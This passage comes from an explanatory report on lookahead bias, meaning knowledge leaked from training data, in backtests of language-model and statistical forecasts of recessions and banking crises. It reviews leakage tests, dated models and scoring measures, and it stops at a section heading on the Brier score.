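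Measured cutoffs often fall earlier than stated ones. According to *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test of models' knowledge of recent events, OpenAI gives a cutoff of July 2024 for gpt-oss-120b, but the model's reliable knowledge ended in about September 2023. The model's own answer for its cutoff was September 2021. Qian and colleagues found that the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on financial facts fell to chance after mid-2021, although Meta gives a cutoff of December 2023. Some developers give no date. Qian and colleagues found no public cutoff for DeepSeek-V3.2, while Li and colleagues list it as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another.

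Qian and colleagues recommend measuring a model's cutoff with dated facts and testing on the period after it. This is safer than trusting the model's own account of its cutoff, but it is risky when the measured date is earlier than the stated one. A model that cannot pick out the inflation rate for March 2023 may still have read that Silicon Valley Bank failed that month. Lopez-Lira and colleagues' warning about failed attempts at recall also applies to this method.

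The release date remains the safer limit, and using it excludes fairly few test events. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page lists January 2026 as both the reliable knowledge cutoff and the training data cutoff, and 9 June 2026 as the release date, so a tester who starts from the release loses a little over four months of events.

Developers can add facts from after a model's training cutoff to the system message of a chat product. Paleka and colleagues cite a report that the system message for Claude's app mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Companies may also change the model behind a name, and Qian and colleagues dropped one model because they could not verify which version they were getting. Testers should therefore use a fixed version, write the system message themselves and switch off web search.

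## Testing a backtest for leaked knowledge

A tester who must use events from before a model's release can still check a backtest for leakage. Lopez-Lira and colleagues proved that the model's answers alone cannot show whether leakage occurred, so each check adds an assumption, such as that nobody could have foreseen a certain event. A check is only as reliable as its assumption, and some of these assumptions are weak when the events are crises.

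### Asking for what nobody could have foreseen

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, split every outcome into two parts:

$$Y_{t+1} = \mu(X_t) + \varepsilon_{t+1}$$

Here Y is the outcome, μ is the best possible forecast from the text X and the other information available at time t, and ε is the remainder, which nobody could forecast. A skilful model's forecasts will be related to μ, but they can be related to ε only if the model has later information. Sarkar and Vafa therefore looked for outcomes that consist almost entirely of ε.

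Researchers used the Covid-19 pandemic to test a model for leaked knowledge. They took 1,000 company earnings calls from September to November 2019, gave Meta's Llama-2 70B the first 2,000 characters of each, and asked for the company's risks in 2020. The prompt told the model to consider only information up to the call. The term "COVID-19", which did not exist when the calls took place, appeared in 6.8% of the answers, and in 12.2% when the researchers left that instruction out.

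Leakage can also raise the frequency of words that were already in use. For a September 2019 call by Zoom, the model listed the pandemic but also competition from rivals as more companies moved to remote work, a risk an analyst might have named at the time. To measure this effect, Sarkar and Vafa repeated the exercise with calls from late 2018 and risks for 2019. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 2.2% of the answers about 2019 and 8.0% of those about 2020. With "supply chain" added, the shares were 19.7% and 26.6%. The supply-chain result is weaker evidence, because companies had other reasons to worry about suppliers in late 2019, such as the trade dispute between the United States and China.

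Their other test used close elections, which political scientists commonly treat as coin tosses. They gave the model biographies of the two main candidates in 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022 and asked which was more likely to win. Even in races decided by two percentage points or less, the model picked the winner 70–80% of the time. Some of this accuracy may come from the biographies themselves, because Sarkar and Vafa downloaded them from Ballotpedia after the elections, and such pages tend to change once a candidate takes office.

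A model that passes such a test may still leak. If the mention rate is 6.8%, a tester who asks about only 20 companies will see no mention of "COVID-19" about a quarter of the time. The model's knowledge of the event may also shape an answer that doesn't mention it.

For the 2008 crisis, a tester could ask the model to list the risks facing a few hundred banks as of June 2007, then search the answers for "TARP", the US bank rescue programme of October 2008, or "Dodd-Frank", the US banking law of 2010. This test would work less well for the 1990 recession, which produced few new terms.

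The election test is harder to adapt to recessions because they are partly predictable. The yield curve gives some warning, so a model that predicts a recession may simply be skilful. The tester would need many smaller events around the crisis that really were unpredictable, such as the direction of the share index on each of the roughly 250 trading days of 2008. A model that got 70% of them right would almost certainly be recalling them from its training data. This would show that the model had memorised information about 2008, but not that it used that information to forecast the recession.

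### The same figures under two dates

Eliseev and Seleznev devised a test that does not require an unforeseeable event. Their example starts on 15 May 2005, when the Federal Reserve's interest rate was 3.0%. Output had grown by 3.6% over the year to the first quarter, and prices by 3.5% over the year to April. They give the model these figures in a prompt, tell it not to use any knowledge from after 15 May 2002, and ask it for the interest rate on 15 May 2006.

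In one answer, the Chinese model Kimi-K2 forecast a Fed rate of 5.0%. Its stated reason was that the Fed had raised rates by 2 to 2.25 points within a year in 1994 and 1999, and could do so again. The Fed raised its rate to 5% in May 2006. The answer doesn't show whether the model worked out the figure or remembered it.

Eliseev and Seleznev therefore send a second prompt with the same figures and the same ban on knowledge after May 2002, but with false dates. It gives today's date as 15 February 2030, labels the figures as late 2029 and January 2030, and asks for the rate in February 2031. A model that follows the ban has the same information both times, so it should give the same range of answers.

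The comparison has four steps:

1. Send the real-date prompt 100 times, at a setting that lets the answers vary.
2. Send the fake-date prompt 100 times.
3. Find the largest gap between the two sets of answers. F(x) is the share of answers at or below x, and D is the biggest difference between the two shares at any x:

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{real}}(x) - F_{\text{fake}}(x) \right|$$

4. Shuffle the 200 answers into two random groups 10,000 times and compute D for each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a D at least as large as the real one. A tiny p-value means that chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

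Fake date test I assumes that a model without later knowledge would make the same forecast for 2005 as for 2030 when given the same figures. The ban starts three years before the real date so that the model should know little about conditions in 2005 beyond the figures in the prompt.

Fake date test II moves the ban to the real date, 15 May 2005, as researchers usually do in a backtest. The model may now use everything it learned about the economy up to that day, such as speeches and news reports, but it has nothing similar for 2030. A difference between the forecasts can therefore come from leakage or from this extra context. The extra context is also a problem, because a model forecasting next year's economy will not have learned the latest news in training, so a backtest can overstate how well it will forecast. A failure in test II points to context alone only if the model has passed test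 I.

Eliseev and Seleznev ran both tests on Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, using 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. Each model forecast the interest rate, inflation and output growth a year ahead. All three models failed both tests on all three variables, even after a correction for the number of dates tried.

In test II, every model's May 2005 forecasts of the interest rate (p < 0.001) and output growth (p ≤ 0.005) differed significantly between the real and fake dates. The inflation forecasts did not differ significantly (p = 0.791 for Kimi-K2, 0.099 for Qwen3 and 0.086 for DeepSeek). The next table, counted from the paper's p-values, gives the number of dates out of 80 on which the forecasts differed at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about four.

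| Dates with a significant difference, test II | Interest rate | Inflation | Output growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 66 | 64 | 68 |
| Qwen3 | 69 | 71 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 68 | 75 | 69 |

The gaps were especially large around 2007–09 and 2020. In November 2008 the interest rate was 1.0%, growth over the year was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. These are sample answers from test I, with a ban on knowledge after November 2005:

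| Forecast of the interest rate a year later | Real date, November 2008 | Fake date, February 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3 | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The Fed's actual rate a year later was zero. Given the real date, the models mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession, but given the fake date, they treated them as an inflation problem that called for higher rates. Kimi-K2 openly broke the ban by mentioning that share prices had fallen 40% from their 2007 peak. DeepSeek used only the three figures in the prompt and judged the weak growth more pressing than the high inflation, so a reader who saw only that answer would have little reason to suspect leaked knowledge.

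Even so, these failures do not prove that the models used the outcome. Share prices fell before November 2008, so a forecaster at the time knew about the fall. Eliseev and Seleznev acknowledge that a model may misread the prompt and treat the forecast date as the limit on its knowledge. They read 20 answers for each combination of model, variable and date for November 2008 and May 2021, and found only a few direct references to anything after the forecast date. For May 2021, DeepSeek forecast growth of 5.2% with the real date and −0.8% with the fake one. It attributed the higher figure to the recovery from the pandemic, which economists at the time also knew about.

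They also checked whether the date itself makes a difference. They set the ban at August 2025, close to the models' release, and varied the date up to 2035. Most forecasts changed little, but Qwen3's growth forecasts depended on the month. Large gaps remained when they compared each real date with the same month of 2030. A tester should therefore change only the year.

A model can also pass on some dates because the forecast is obvious. In 2009, and again from May 2020 to February 2021, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3 had p-values of 1.000 for the interest rate, which means they gave practically identical answers for the real and fake dates. The rate was already at zero, so they would probably have forecast zero even without remembering what followed. The test therefore could not detect leaked knowledge on those dates, which fell during or just after the two crises.

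A tester could adapt the method to recessions by asking the model for the probability that output will fall, as in the SPF, and comparing its answers under the two dates. The method requires only the model's answers, so it works on closed models and without data on outcomes. Because each date has its own 200 answers, the tester can also examine a single crisis, which is impossible with a score.

Changing the date does not work for a backtest that relies on documents, however. A newspaper from 2007 names Bear Stearns and President Bush, so nobody can plausibly redate it to 2030. Adding more economic series can also undermine the test, because a model given twenty figures from 2008 may recognise the year whatever date the prompt states. Both sets of answers would then contain leakage, and the test could miss it. Testers should also report how far apart the probabilities are, since with 100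 answers on each side a difference of a few points can be statistically significant.

### Measuring recall directly

Zhenyu Gao, Wenxi Jiang and Yutong Yan, in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, first measure how strongly a model remembers an outcome and then check whether its forecasts do better where the memory is stronger. They give Llama-3.3-70B a company's name and a date, with no news, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day. The model may answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to each candidate, and they add up two of these:

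$$\text{LAP} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

They call this number lookahead propensity. A value near 1 means the model commits to an answer, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the day its shares soared, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

Between 2012 and 2023 the average was 0.41. In about 42% of cases the model put nearly all its probability on "unknown", and in about 23% the value was 0.95 or higher. The model's training data ends in December 2023, and across 7,806 questions about 2024 the highest value was below 0.0001.

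A model could commit to an answer and be wrong, so Gao, Jiang and Yan checked whether P(up) − P(down) predicts the actual return. In the half of cases with stronger recall, an increase in this difference from 0 to 1 was associated with a return 0.31 percentage points higher. The relationship was not significant in the other half.

The last step is to find out whether these memories get into the forecasts. The model now reads a news headline and rates it as good, neutral or bad for the share price, scored as 1, 0 or −1. They fit this equation:

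$$r = \varphi F + \eta\,\text{LAP} + \delta\,(F \times \text{LAP}) + \text{constants for each company and date} + u$$

Here r is the next day's return, F is the forecast from the headline and u is the error. The coefficient δ measures how much more strongly the forecast predicts the return when recall is strong. If the model forecasts only from the headline, δ should be zero, so a positive δ signals leakage. The paper also runs this test on forecasts of company investment based on earnings calls.

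| | Share returns | Company investment |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the outcome per step in the forecast, no recall (φ) | 0.141 points | 0.534 points |
| Additional rise at full recall (δ) | 0.162 points | 0.512 points |
| t-statistic of δ, before the cutoff | 3.64 | 2.01 |
| t-statistic of δ, after the cutoff | 1.06 | 1.35 |

A one-step rise in the headline forecast was associated with a return 0.14 points higher when the model had no recall of the outcome and 0.30 points higher when it recalled the outcome with certainty.

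The headline forecasts predicted returns better after the cutoff (0.44 points per step) than before it (0.21), so that comparison alone would have shown no sign of leakage. Sarkar and Vafa had warned about this kind of comparison because some periods are easier to forecast than others.

The results after the cutoff are weaker evidence than they appear, because recall in 2024 was so close to zero everywhere that the equation had almost no variation from which to estimate δ. The collapse of recall is much more convincing. P(up) − P(down) still predicted company investment after the cutoff, with a t-statistic of 2.98, which is awkward because the model could not have memorized those outcomes. The values were tiny, and this version compared companies within an industry rather than with their own past, so the signal may have picked up differences between types of company.

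In the conference slides *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Jingyu He (2026) noted that cases with strong recall tend to involve large companies, crisis periods and heavy news coverage, and that forecasts may be more accurate in such cases for reasons other than memory. He suggested repeating the test with the wrong date or the wrong company, which should make the effect disappear if it comes from memory. He also pointed out that the recall question differs from the forecasting question. A model may recall an outcome without using it in its forecast, or a headline may trigger recall that a bare date does not.

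His most serious objection for crisis forecasting is that a perfect memory can escape the test. Suppose that the foreseeable and unforeseeable parts of the outcome vary equally, and that a share k of the unforeseeable part leaks into the forecast. The rise in the outcome for each unit of the forecast is then:

$$\text{slope} = \frac{1 + k}{1 + k^2}$$

With no leakage (k = 0), the slope is 1. With half leaked, it is 1.2, which the test can detect. With everything leaked (k = 1), the forecast equals the outcome and the slope is 1 again. If the model has memorized some outcomes perfectly and others not at all, δ is zero. The June 2026 version of *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* excludes this case by assumption. The assumption may be reasonable for a company's daily share price, but any current model has memorized that the United States had a recession in 2008.

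US recessions also lack the necessary variation. If recall is close to 1 for all of them, the tester has no poorly remembered recessions to compare. Banking crises around the world suit the method better, since a model probably remembers Iceland's crisis better than Azerbaijan's. But asking whether a country had a banking crisis in a given year would make recall look high, because most countries had no crisis in most years and a model can confidently answer no without remembering anything. A question with evenly balanced answers, such as whether the country's growth rose or fell that year, would measure recall better.

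Closed models are another obstacle because only some companies let users see the probabilities. Gao, Jiang and Yan suggest asking the same question many times and counting how often each answer appears. This is cruder, and it multiplies the cost by the number of repetitions.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

When a model fails one of these tests, either it used leaked knowledge or the test's assumption was wrong. A wrong assumption is very unlikely when an answer dated 2019 mentions "COVID-19". It is more plausible in the fake date tests, where a model may have misunderstood the ban, and in the recall test, where the tester can mistake fame for memory. In each case, the tester still needs further evidence before attributing the backtest's score to skill.

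The tests also give no reliable way to subtract the leakage from the score. Jingyu He suggests using the forecast's value at zero recall as a conservative estimate. For share returns, that would be 0.14 points per step instead of 0.21. In a crisis backtest, the cases with little recall would mostly be calm years and crises in countries with little news coverage, so the estimate would leave out the events the company advertised.

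A backtest can pass these tests despite leakage if there are too few questions, the interest rate is stuck at zero, the model recognises the year under both dates, or it has memorised the outcome perfectly. A pass also applies only to the model version, prompt and data tested. Eliseev and Seleznev recommend checking their assumption again for each new experiment. For crises, this means running the tests on the crisis dates with the backtest's own prompt, since a pass on quiet years is weak evidence that nothing leaked about 2008.

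Testers can also produce a false pass by accident if they rewrite the prompt each time the model fails and stop at the first version that passes. The model may still be using leaked knowledge that this particular test doesn't detect. Testers should publish the number of versions they tried and check the final prompt with a test they did not use during the rewriting.

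## Using models trained only on the past

Economists have often backtested statistical models of banking crises and recessions by re-estimating them at every forecast date, and a few developers have trained language models only on text from before a set date. Some hindsight remains in both cases, because the people who choose the data and methods know which crises happened.

### Regression against machine learning on banking crises

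Economists disagree about whether machine learning predicts banking crises better than simple regression. The usual method, logistic regression, turns a handful of economic indicators into a probability, much as the yield-curve equation does with one. Machine-learning methods can find more complicated patterns. A random forest, for example, averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases by yes-or-no tests such as whether credit grew by more than 3%.

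Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, compared logistic regression with four machine-learning methods on 22 crises in 15 advanced countries. Each model estimated the probability that a crisis would start between 5 and 12 quarters later. Their main score gives equal weight to missed crises and false alarms:

$$\text{usefulness} = 1 - (\text{share of pre-crisis quarters missed} + \text{share of quiet quarters with a false alarm})$$

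A perfect model scores 1, and someone who always warns or never warns scores 0. When the models were trained and tested on the same data, the random forest scored 0.990 and the regression 0.511. In a backtest that re-estimated every model each quarter from the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2016, the regression scored highest, and the machine-learning methods often did worse than always giving the same answer. The result held for other scoring measures, crisis lists and sets of variables.

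Beutel and colleagues blame overfitting. A model with many adjustable parameters can reproduce every quirk of a few past crises, and most of those quirks will not recur. A company that reports how well its system "explains" past crises is reporting the same kind of figure as the 0.990.

Their backtest also allows for the delay in classifying quarters. A quarter counts as pre-crisis if a crisis begins up to 12 quarters later, so in early 2006 nobody could yet classify most quarters after early 2003. The model for that date therefore learns only from quarters up to early 2003, plus any later ones that could already be classified because a crisis had begun.

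Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, reached the opposite conclusion, finding that all their machine-learning models except single decision trees beat logistic regression.

| | Beutel and colleagues | Bluwstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 15 countries, 1970–2016, quarterly | 17 countries, 1870–2016, annual |
| Crises | 22 | 49 |
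| Warning period | 5 to 12 quarters before a crisis | 1 to 2 years before a crisis |
| Yield curve among the indicators | no | yes, domestic and global |
| Test | re-estimation every quarter from 2005 | cross-validation and forecasting |
| Winner | logistic regression | extremely randomised trees, a relative of the random forest |

When Bluwstein and colleagues set both models to catch 80% of crises, the false alarm rate was 31% for the regression and 18% for the best machine-learning model. They give these figures in their summary without specifying which of their two tests produced them. The rates are probably the share of quiet years in which each model gave a false warning. If so, and if they held across the whole dataset of 1,249 country-years, the better model would give about 76 correct warnings and 208 false ones, so roughly three warnings in four would still be wrong.

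Fouliard, Howell and Rey (2021) use another approach, sequential prediction, in *Answering the Queen*. They combine forecasts from many models, with weights that change over time, and don't assume that any model is the true one. A version of the paper with Stavrakeva as a fourth author reports predicting systemic crises twelve quarters ahead with few false signals relative to correct ones. According to Bluwstein and colleagues, the data cover seven countries from 1985 to 2018, and the method did better than a regression.

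The number of crises probably explains part of the disagreement. A flexible model needs many examples, and Bluwstein and colleagues had more than twice as many crises as Beutel and colleagues, who found that their own models forecast much worse when they shortened the sample. But seven countries cannot have had many crises since 1985 either, and machine learning still forecast better there. Perhaps averaging several models kept it from overfitting.

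The type of test matters too. In cross-validation, the tester splits the data into parts and tests the model on each part after training it on all the others. A model tested on the crisis of 1907 may then have been trained on data from 2008, which is leakage in the strict sense. Beutel and colleagues used cross-validation only to choose their models' settings, not to score the models, and only on data from before the test period. The type of test cannot be the whole explanation, because machine learning also won in Bluwstein and colleagues' forecasting test, which runs forward in time.

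A third candidate is the yield curve. Bluwstein and colleagues found that it and credit growth were the two most important predictors, and that they interact. Many crises came when domestic credit was growing fast and the global yield curve was flat or inverted. Trees can detect such combinations automatically, whereas a researcher has to specify them in a regression. Beutel and colleagues' ten indicators do not include the yield curve, so their trees could not detect this one.

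Finally, 13 of Beutel and colleagues' 22 crises came before the global crisis of 2007–08. Most of the nine left for the test were part of that crisis, so a model that happens to suit 2008 will do well on most of the test. Neither study shows which method is better, and an AI system that beats only one of the methods has not been shown to beat the best available early-warning model.

### Refitted models of recessions

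Disputes over predicting US recessions are more about data than method. In *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction*, Billakanti and Shin (2025) replaced each of 122 monthly economic series with a yes-or-no signal for whether the series was unusually weak by its own historical standards. They fed the signals into a logistic regression, re-estimated it every month, and forecast recessions 3, 6 and 12 months ahead for 1990 to 2024. The US was in recession for 36 of those 420 months.

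The main score combines the share of warnings that are right with the share of recession months that a model flags, across all warning thresholds. Random guessing scores 0.086 and a perfect model scores 1. At a three-month horizon, the yes-or-no signals scored 0.718. XGBoost, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, scored 0.584 on the original series.

To test how well 36 recession months can support such a ranking, Billakanti and Shin resampled the forecasts at random 1,000 times. The range was 0.41 to 0.90 for the winner and 0.30 to 0.81 for XGBoost. XGBoost beat the winner in only 2.4% of the samples at the three-month horizon, but in about a third of them at six and twelve months. The winner's lead is therefore fairly solid only at three months.

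The new model's Brier scores were also poor at longer horizons, and a year ahead it did no better than a constant forecast. The United States was in recession in about 16% of months between 1960 and 1989, and a forecaster who had given that probability every month from 1990 on would have scored 0.085, where lower is better. The model scored 0.049 at three months, 0.082 at six and 0.087 at twelve.

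Billakanti and Shin do not mention using old data vintages or allowing for the months the NBER takes to announce a recession. They say the definitive test of their method is whether it continues to perform in real time. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues, at the San Francisco Fed, did use old vintages. To measure how much the choice of vintage matters, they ran their model of conventional ("hard") data three times, with the figures available on the forecast date, with those available a month later, and with today's figures. Their scores are of the same kind as Billakanti and Shin's, and higher is better.

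| Figures given to the model | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As available on the forecast date | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.478 | 0.315 |
| As available one month later | 0.663 | 0.562 | 0.499 | 0.429 |
| Today's figures | 0.670 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.538 |

Using today's revised data made little difference to forecasts up to six months ahead, but it raised the score for forecasts a year ahead by 70%. A backtest on revised data therefore inflates scores most at the horizon where experts are weakest and an AI system has the most to gain. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the twelve-month results cover only three recessions.

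Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues also compared this hard-data model with their "soft-data" model, which uses surveys and the tone of the news. They counted a probability of at least 25% as a warning of a recession within six months. Of the 43 months that were followed by a recession in that time, the soft-data model flagged 23 and the hard-data model flagged 17. The soft-data model also gave 64 false alarms, compared with 17 from the hard-data model.

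On most measures, a model with both hard and soft data predicted recessions better than a model with either alone, up to six months ahead. In July 2022, during the "vibecession", the soft-data model put the chance of a recession at 61%, the hard-data model put it near zero, and the combined model put it at 13%. In September 2007, the combined model gave 88%, compared with 21% from the hard-data model and 25% from the soft-data model. No recorded group of experts gave a probability close to 88% that month. Neither the hard-data nor the soft-data model predicted the 2020 recession before it began.

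### The hindsight that refitting leaves in

Economists in 2007 did not have the model that produces the 88% for September 2007, although nothing in the re-estimation is wrong. Three of the model's soft-data series are indexes that researchers built from old texts much later: an index of economic policy uncertainty in 2016, a daily index of news sentiment in 2022, and an index of the tone of the Federal Reserve's regional reports in 2024. The researchers who built the last one were testing whether it could forecast recessions, and they already knew when the recessions had happened.

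Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues acknowledged this problem and reran the combined model without the three indexes. Its score six months ahead fell from 0.559 to 0.543, still above the 0.478 for hard data alone. Its score a year ahead fell from 0.382 to 0.329, so most of its gain over hard data at that horizon depended on indexes that nobody had at the time.

Hindsight can also enter through the recession dates a model learns from. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues treat each outcome as known once the months it covers have passed. In their backtest, the January 2008 model could therefore learn that a recession had begun that month, eleven months before the NBER announced it. This hindsight cannot explain the 88% figure from September 2007, because the recession had not started yet, but it could improve the forecasts made during 2008. Kotchoni and Stevanovic (2025), in *State-Dependent Forecasting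 of Economic Activity*, avoid the problem by using recession dates only up to the latest turning point the NBER had announced. They also reject models that take last quarter's recession status as an input, since nobody knows it on the forecast date.

Banking crises raise the same problem in a worse form, because the lists of crises were compiled later. Beutel and colleagues' model for 2005 is trained on a European crisis database that economists published in 2017. They also leave out crises of purely foreign origin, arguing that a model of domestic conditions could not have predicted them. That is reasonable when comparing methods, but a forecaster in 2006 could not have known which crises to leave out, so their scores overstate how many crises such a model would have predicted.

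Hindsight is harder to remove from the choice of indicators. Beutel and colleagues fixed their variables before the test, to avoid trying many and keeping those that happened to work, but they did so after the crises. They note that the first well-known studies in the field, from the 1990s, dealt more with currency crises than with banking crises. Their measure of excess credit matches one that bank regulators adopted in 2010, after the crisis it would have predicted. Still, Bluwstein and colleagues cite work from 2002 that already tied credit growth to crises, so an alert economist could have picked the variable in time, though it is difficult to say how many would have.

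Choosing a method can also introduce hindsight. Billakanti and Shin tried several ways of setting the threshold for a "weak" series. One threshold for all series scored 0.398 a year ahead, a separate one for each sector scored 0.508, and one for each series scored 0.313. They treated the simplest rule as their main result and reported the rest as checks. If a developer tried these rules and published only the 0.508, the result would benefit from hindsight even if each step was done correctly.

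A tester can reduce this kind of hindsight by letting an automatic procedure choose the variables and rules from earlier data, as Michaillat did for recessions. Some hindsight remains, because someone living today still has to list the candidates. The fairest comparison is therefore between an AI system and a statistical model that both benefit from hindsight, shown alongside the recorded expert forecasts, which are the only ones made without it.

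### Language models with a cutoff date

*DatedGPT* presents twelve models with 1.3 billion weights each and yearly training-data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Training one model took about 2,000 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

Its developers filtered web pages by the date a crawler saved them, not the date on the page. A page saved in 2015 may date from the 1990s, which does no harm, but it cannot report what happened in 2016. This avoids a problem with search engines, whose date filters return pages that have since been updated.

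A raw language model only continues text, so developers train it further on questions with good answers. The usual example answers come from recent models or from people writing today, and either could introduce later knowledge. For DatedGPT, a current model wrote about 60,000 question-and-answer pairs for each year from that year's documents, using only words from the source document plus connecting words such as pronouns and conjunctions. A script discarded pairs that broke this rule. A small risk remains because a current model also picked the documents, and later events may have influenced its choices.

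The developers then checked that the models lacked later knowledge. They measured how predictable texts from different years were to each model, and the trend reversed at the model's cutoff. The 2024 model also made up a wrong answer when asked about Claude Code, a programming tool released in February 2025. Lopez-Lira and colleagues showed that failed recall is little proof that an ordinary model lacks the knowledge. Here it supports a stronger guarantee, because the developers know when the crawler saved every page.

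Because the models differ mainly in their cutoffs, they also allow a direct measurement of leakage. The developers took about 61,000 headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024 and had a model rate each as good, neutral or bad for the share price. In the clean version, the model trained up to the previous year rated each year's headlines. In the leaky version, the 2024 model rated all of them. They then split the leaky rating into the clean rating and the difference between the two:

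$$r = \beta_1 s_{\text{clean}} + \beta_2\,(s_{\text{leaky}} - s_{\text{clean}}) + \text{constants for each company and date} + \text{error}$$

Here r is the next day's return, and β₂ would be zero if later training added nothing useful. A one-standard-deviation increase in the added part was associated with a return 26.4 basis points (0.264 percentage points) higher, with a t-statistic of 10.65.

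That figure shows that the leak is real, but it doesn't measure how much leakage inflated the result. On their own, the clean ratings were worth 28.3 basis points per standard deviation and the leaky ones 33.0, so a backtest with the 2024 model would have overstated the skill of its ratings by about a sixth. The developers think better training text is an unlikely explanation, because every yearly model was trained on the same amount of text.

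They ran the same test on two other families of dated models. A series by Kelly and colleagues (2026), with 4 billion weights, gained more from later knowledge, at 40.1 basis points. ChronoGPT, which Songrun He and colleagues introduced in 2025, gained nothing, but it also had little skill. Larger models may memorize more and so leak more, though comparing two families with different training cannot establish that. If they do, tests on small dated models underestimate the gain for the large models that companies sell.

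### When later training data do not help

Later training data can also make forecasts worse. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) forecast share returns in the United States and 13 other markets up to a year ahead, using five types of model that learn from series of numbers instead of text. Each type had a separate version for every year-end training cutoff. They gave every version the same past returns, so only the training differed.

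When models trained on US data forecast the US market, the version whose training data ended before the forecast date beat the average of the three later versions in 18 of 20 cases. Average error, measured as a percentage of the error of a simple historical average, fell by 0.72 points with one more year of data from before the forecast date. It rose by 5.65 points with the next year of data, the first to reach past that date. When the models were trained on markets worldwide, the later versions did slightly better in the typical case, but adding data on the common factors behind share returns put the earlier version ahead again.

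Simple algebra shows how extra knowledge can hurt. Let e be the error of the clean forecast, and r the amount by which later training moves the forecast. Then:

$$\text{new squared error} = (e - r)^2 = e^2 - 2er + r^2$$

If e is the outcome minus the clean forecast, and r is the change from the clean forecast to the new one, the new forecast has a lower squared error on average only if 2er is larger than r² on average. For example, if the clean forecast is 2% and the outcome is 5%, e is 3 points. Raising the forecast by 2 points cuts the squared error from 9 to 1, but raising it by 7 points increases the squared error to 16. Chen and colleagues found that later training changed the forecasts a good deal, but rarely in the right direction by the right amount.

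Leakage can still distort crisis backtests. A model of number series learns general patterns, and patterns from a later period may not suit an earlier one. A language model can also learn that a recession began in December 2007, which can only help it forecast that recession. Chen and colleagues say that a forecast made with leaked data is not clean just because the leak failed to improve it. They recommend recording the dates of the input data and the date of the training data separately. Their results rule out subtracting a standard allowance for leakage from a model's score, because leakage raises some scores and lowers others. They also point out that their model designs did not exist on the historical forecast dates, so even the cleanest version relies on later knowledge.

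### What a dated model can tell about a stronger one

Dated language models remove training leakage almost completely, but they are poor forecasters. The DatedGPT models scored between 23% and 24% on a four-option multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, about what guessing would give. They followed instructions exactly about a third of the time, so a tester who asks one for the probability of a recession may not get a usable answer. They compare well with other models of their size, but nobody proposes that a finance ministry use a model that small.

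Success would therefore be more informative than failure. If a dated model beat the SPF panel over several years, its skill would be genuine, and a stronger model could presumably do at least as well. But the dated model would probably fail, and we would learn nothing about the stronger model from that.

The available cutoffs also limit the test. The earliest DatedGPT model has a 2013 cutoff, so none of the models can be tested on predicting the 2008 crisis. Since 2013, the United States has had one recession, in 2020, plus the false alarm of 2022 and the bank runs of 2023. A model with a cutoff before the crisis would need a large body of text verifiably saved before 2007, which the crawls used for DatedGPT do not provide.

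A more practical use of a dated model is to run it beside the strong one on the same questions, some from before the strong model's cutoff and some from after its release. Suppose the strong model leads by 0.03 in Brier score on the recent questions and by 0.12 on the old ones. If the two sets are equally hard, its greater ability should help about equally on both, so the extra 0.09 would be evidence of leakage. The comparison needs a dated model whose training data ends before the old questions were asked. It also needs enough recent questions to measure the smaller lead, and recent questions about crises are scarce.

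## Scoring forecasts when there are few crises

A backtest free of leakage can still mislead if its score hides the errors that matter, or if it covers too few crises to tell skill from luck. The experts' record shows how the usual scores go wrong. Forecasting in April for the following year, the private forecasters An and colleagues studied made 156 errors in 1,306 country-years (148 missed recessions and 8 false alarms), three more than if they had never forecast a recession. In October, with six more months of news, they still made 157.

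The April forecasts still had some value. Of the 13 recessions they predicted, 5 (38%) occurred, whereas only 12% of all country-years were recessions.

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that are right, so a miss and a false alarm lower it equally. Suppose an AI system caught 60 of the 153 recessions and gave 60 false alarms. Its 93 misses and 60 false alarms would make 153 errors. Its accuracy would be 88.3%, the same as that of a forecaster who never predicted a recession, even though any finance ministry would prefer the AI system.

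Weather forecasters ran into this problem in 1884. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, describes how John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published 2,803 tornado forecasts, of which 96.6% were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed a better measure that November:

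$$\text{Peirce's score} = \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{all events}} - \frac{\text{false alarms}}{\text{all non-events}}$$

This score, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, is the same measure as Beutel and colleagues' "usefulness". A forecaster who always warns or never warns scores 0. Finley caught 28 of 51 tornadoes and gave 72 false alarms on 2,752 quiet occasions, so he scored 0.52. The private forecasters score 0.03 for April of the year before, and the imaginary AI system scores 0.34.

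*Forecasting threshold exceedance of atmospheric variables at a specific location* (2026) uses the score as the main yes-or-no measure for rare weather extremes because it does not depend directly on the base rate. But false alarms barely lower the score when events are rare. Finley's 72 false alarms made up 72% of his warnings, yet they lowered his score by only 0.026. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page by Australian weather researchers, notes that the score is close to the plain hit rate in such cases.

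### How little the Brier score moves

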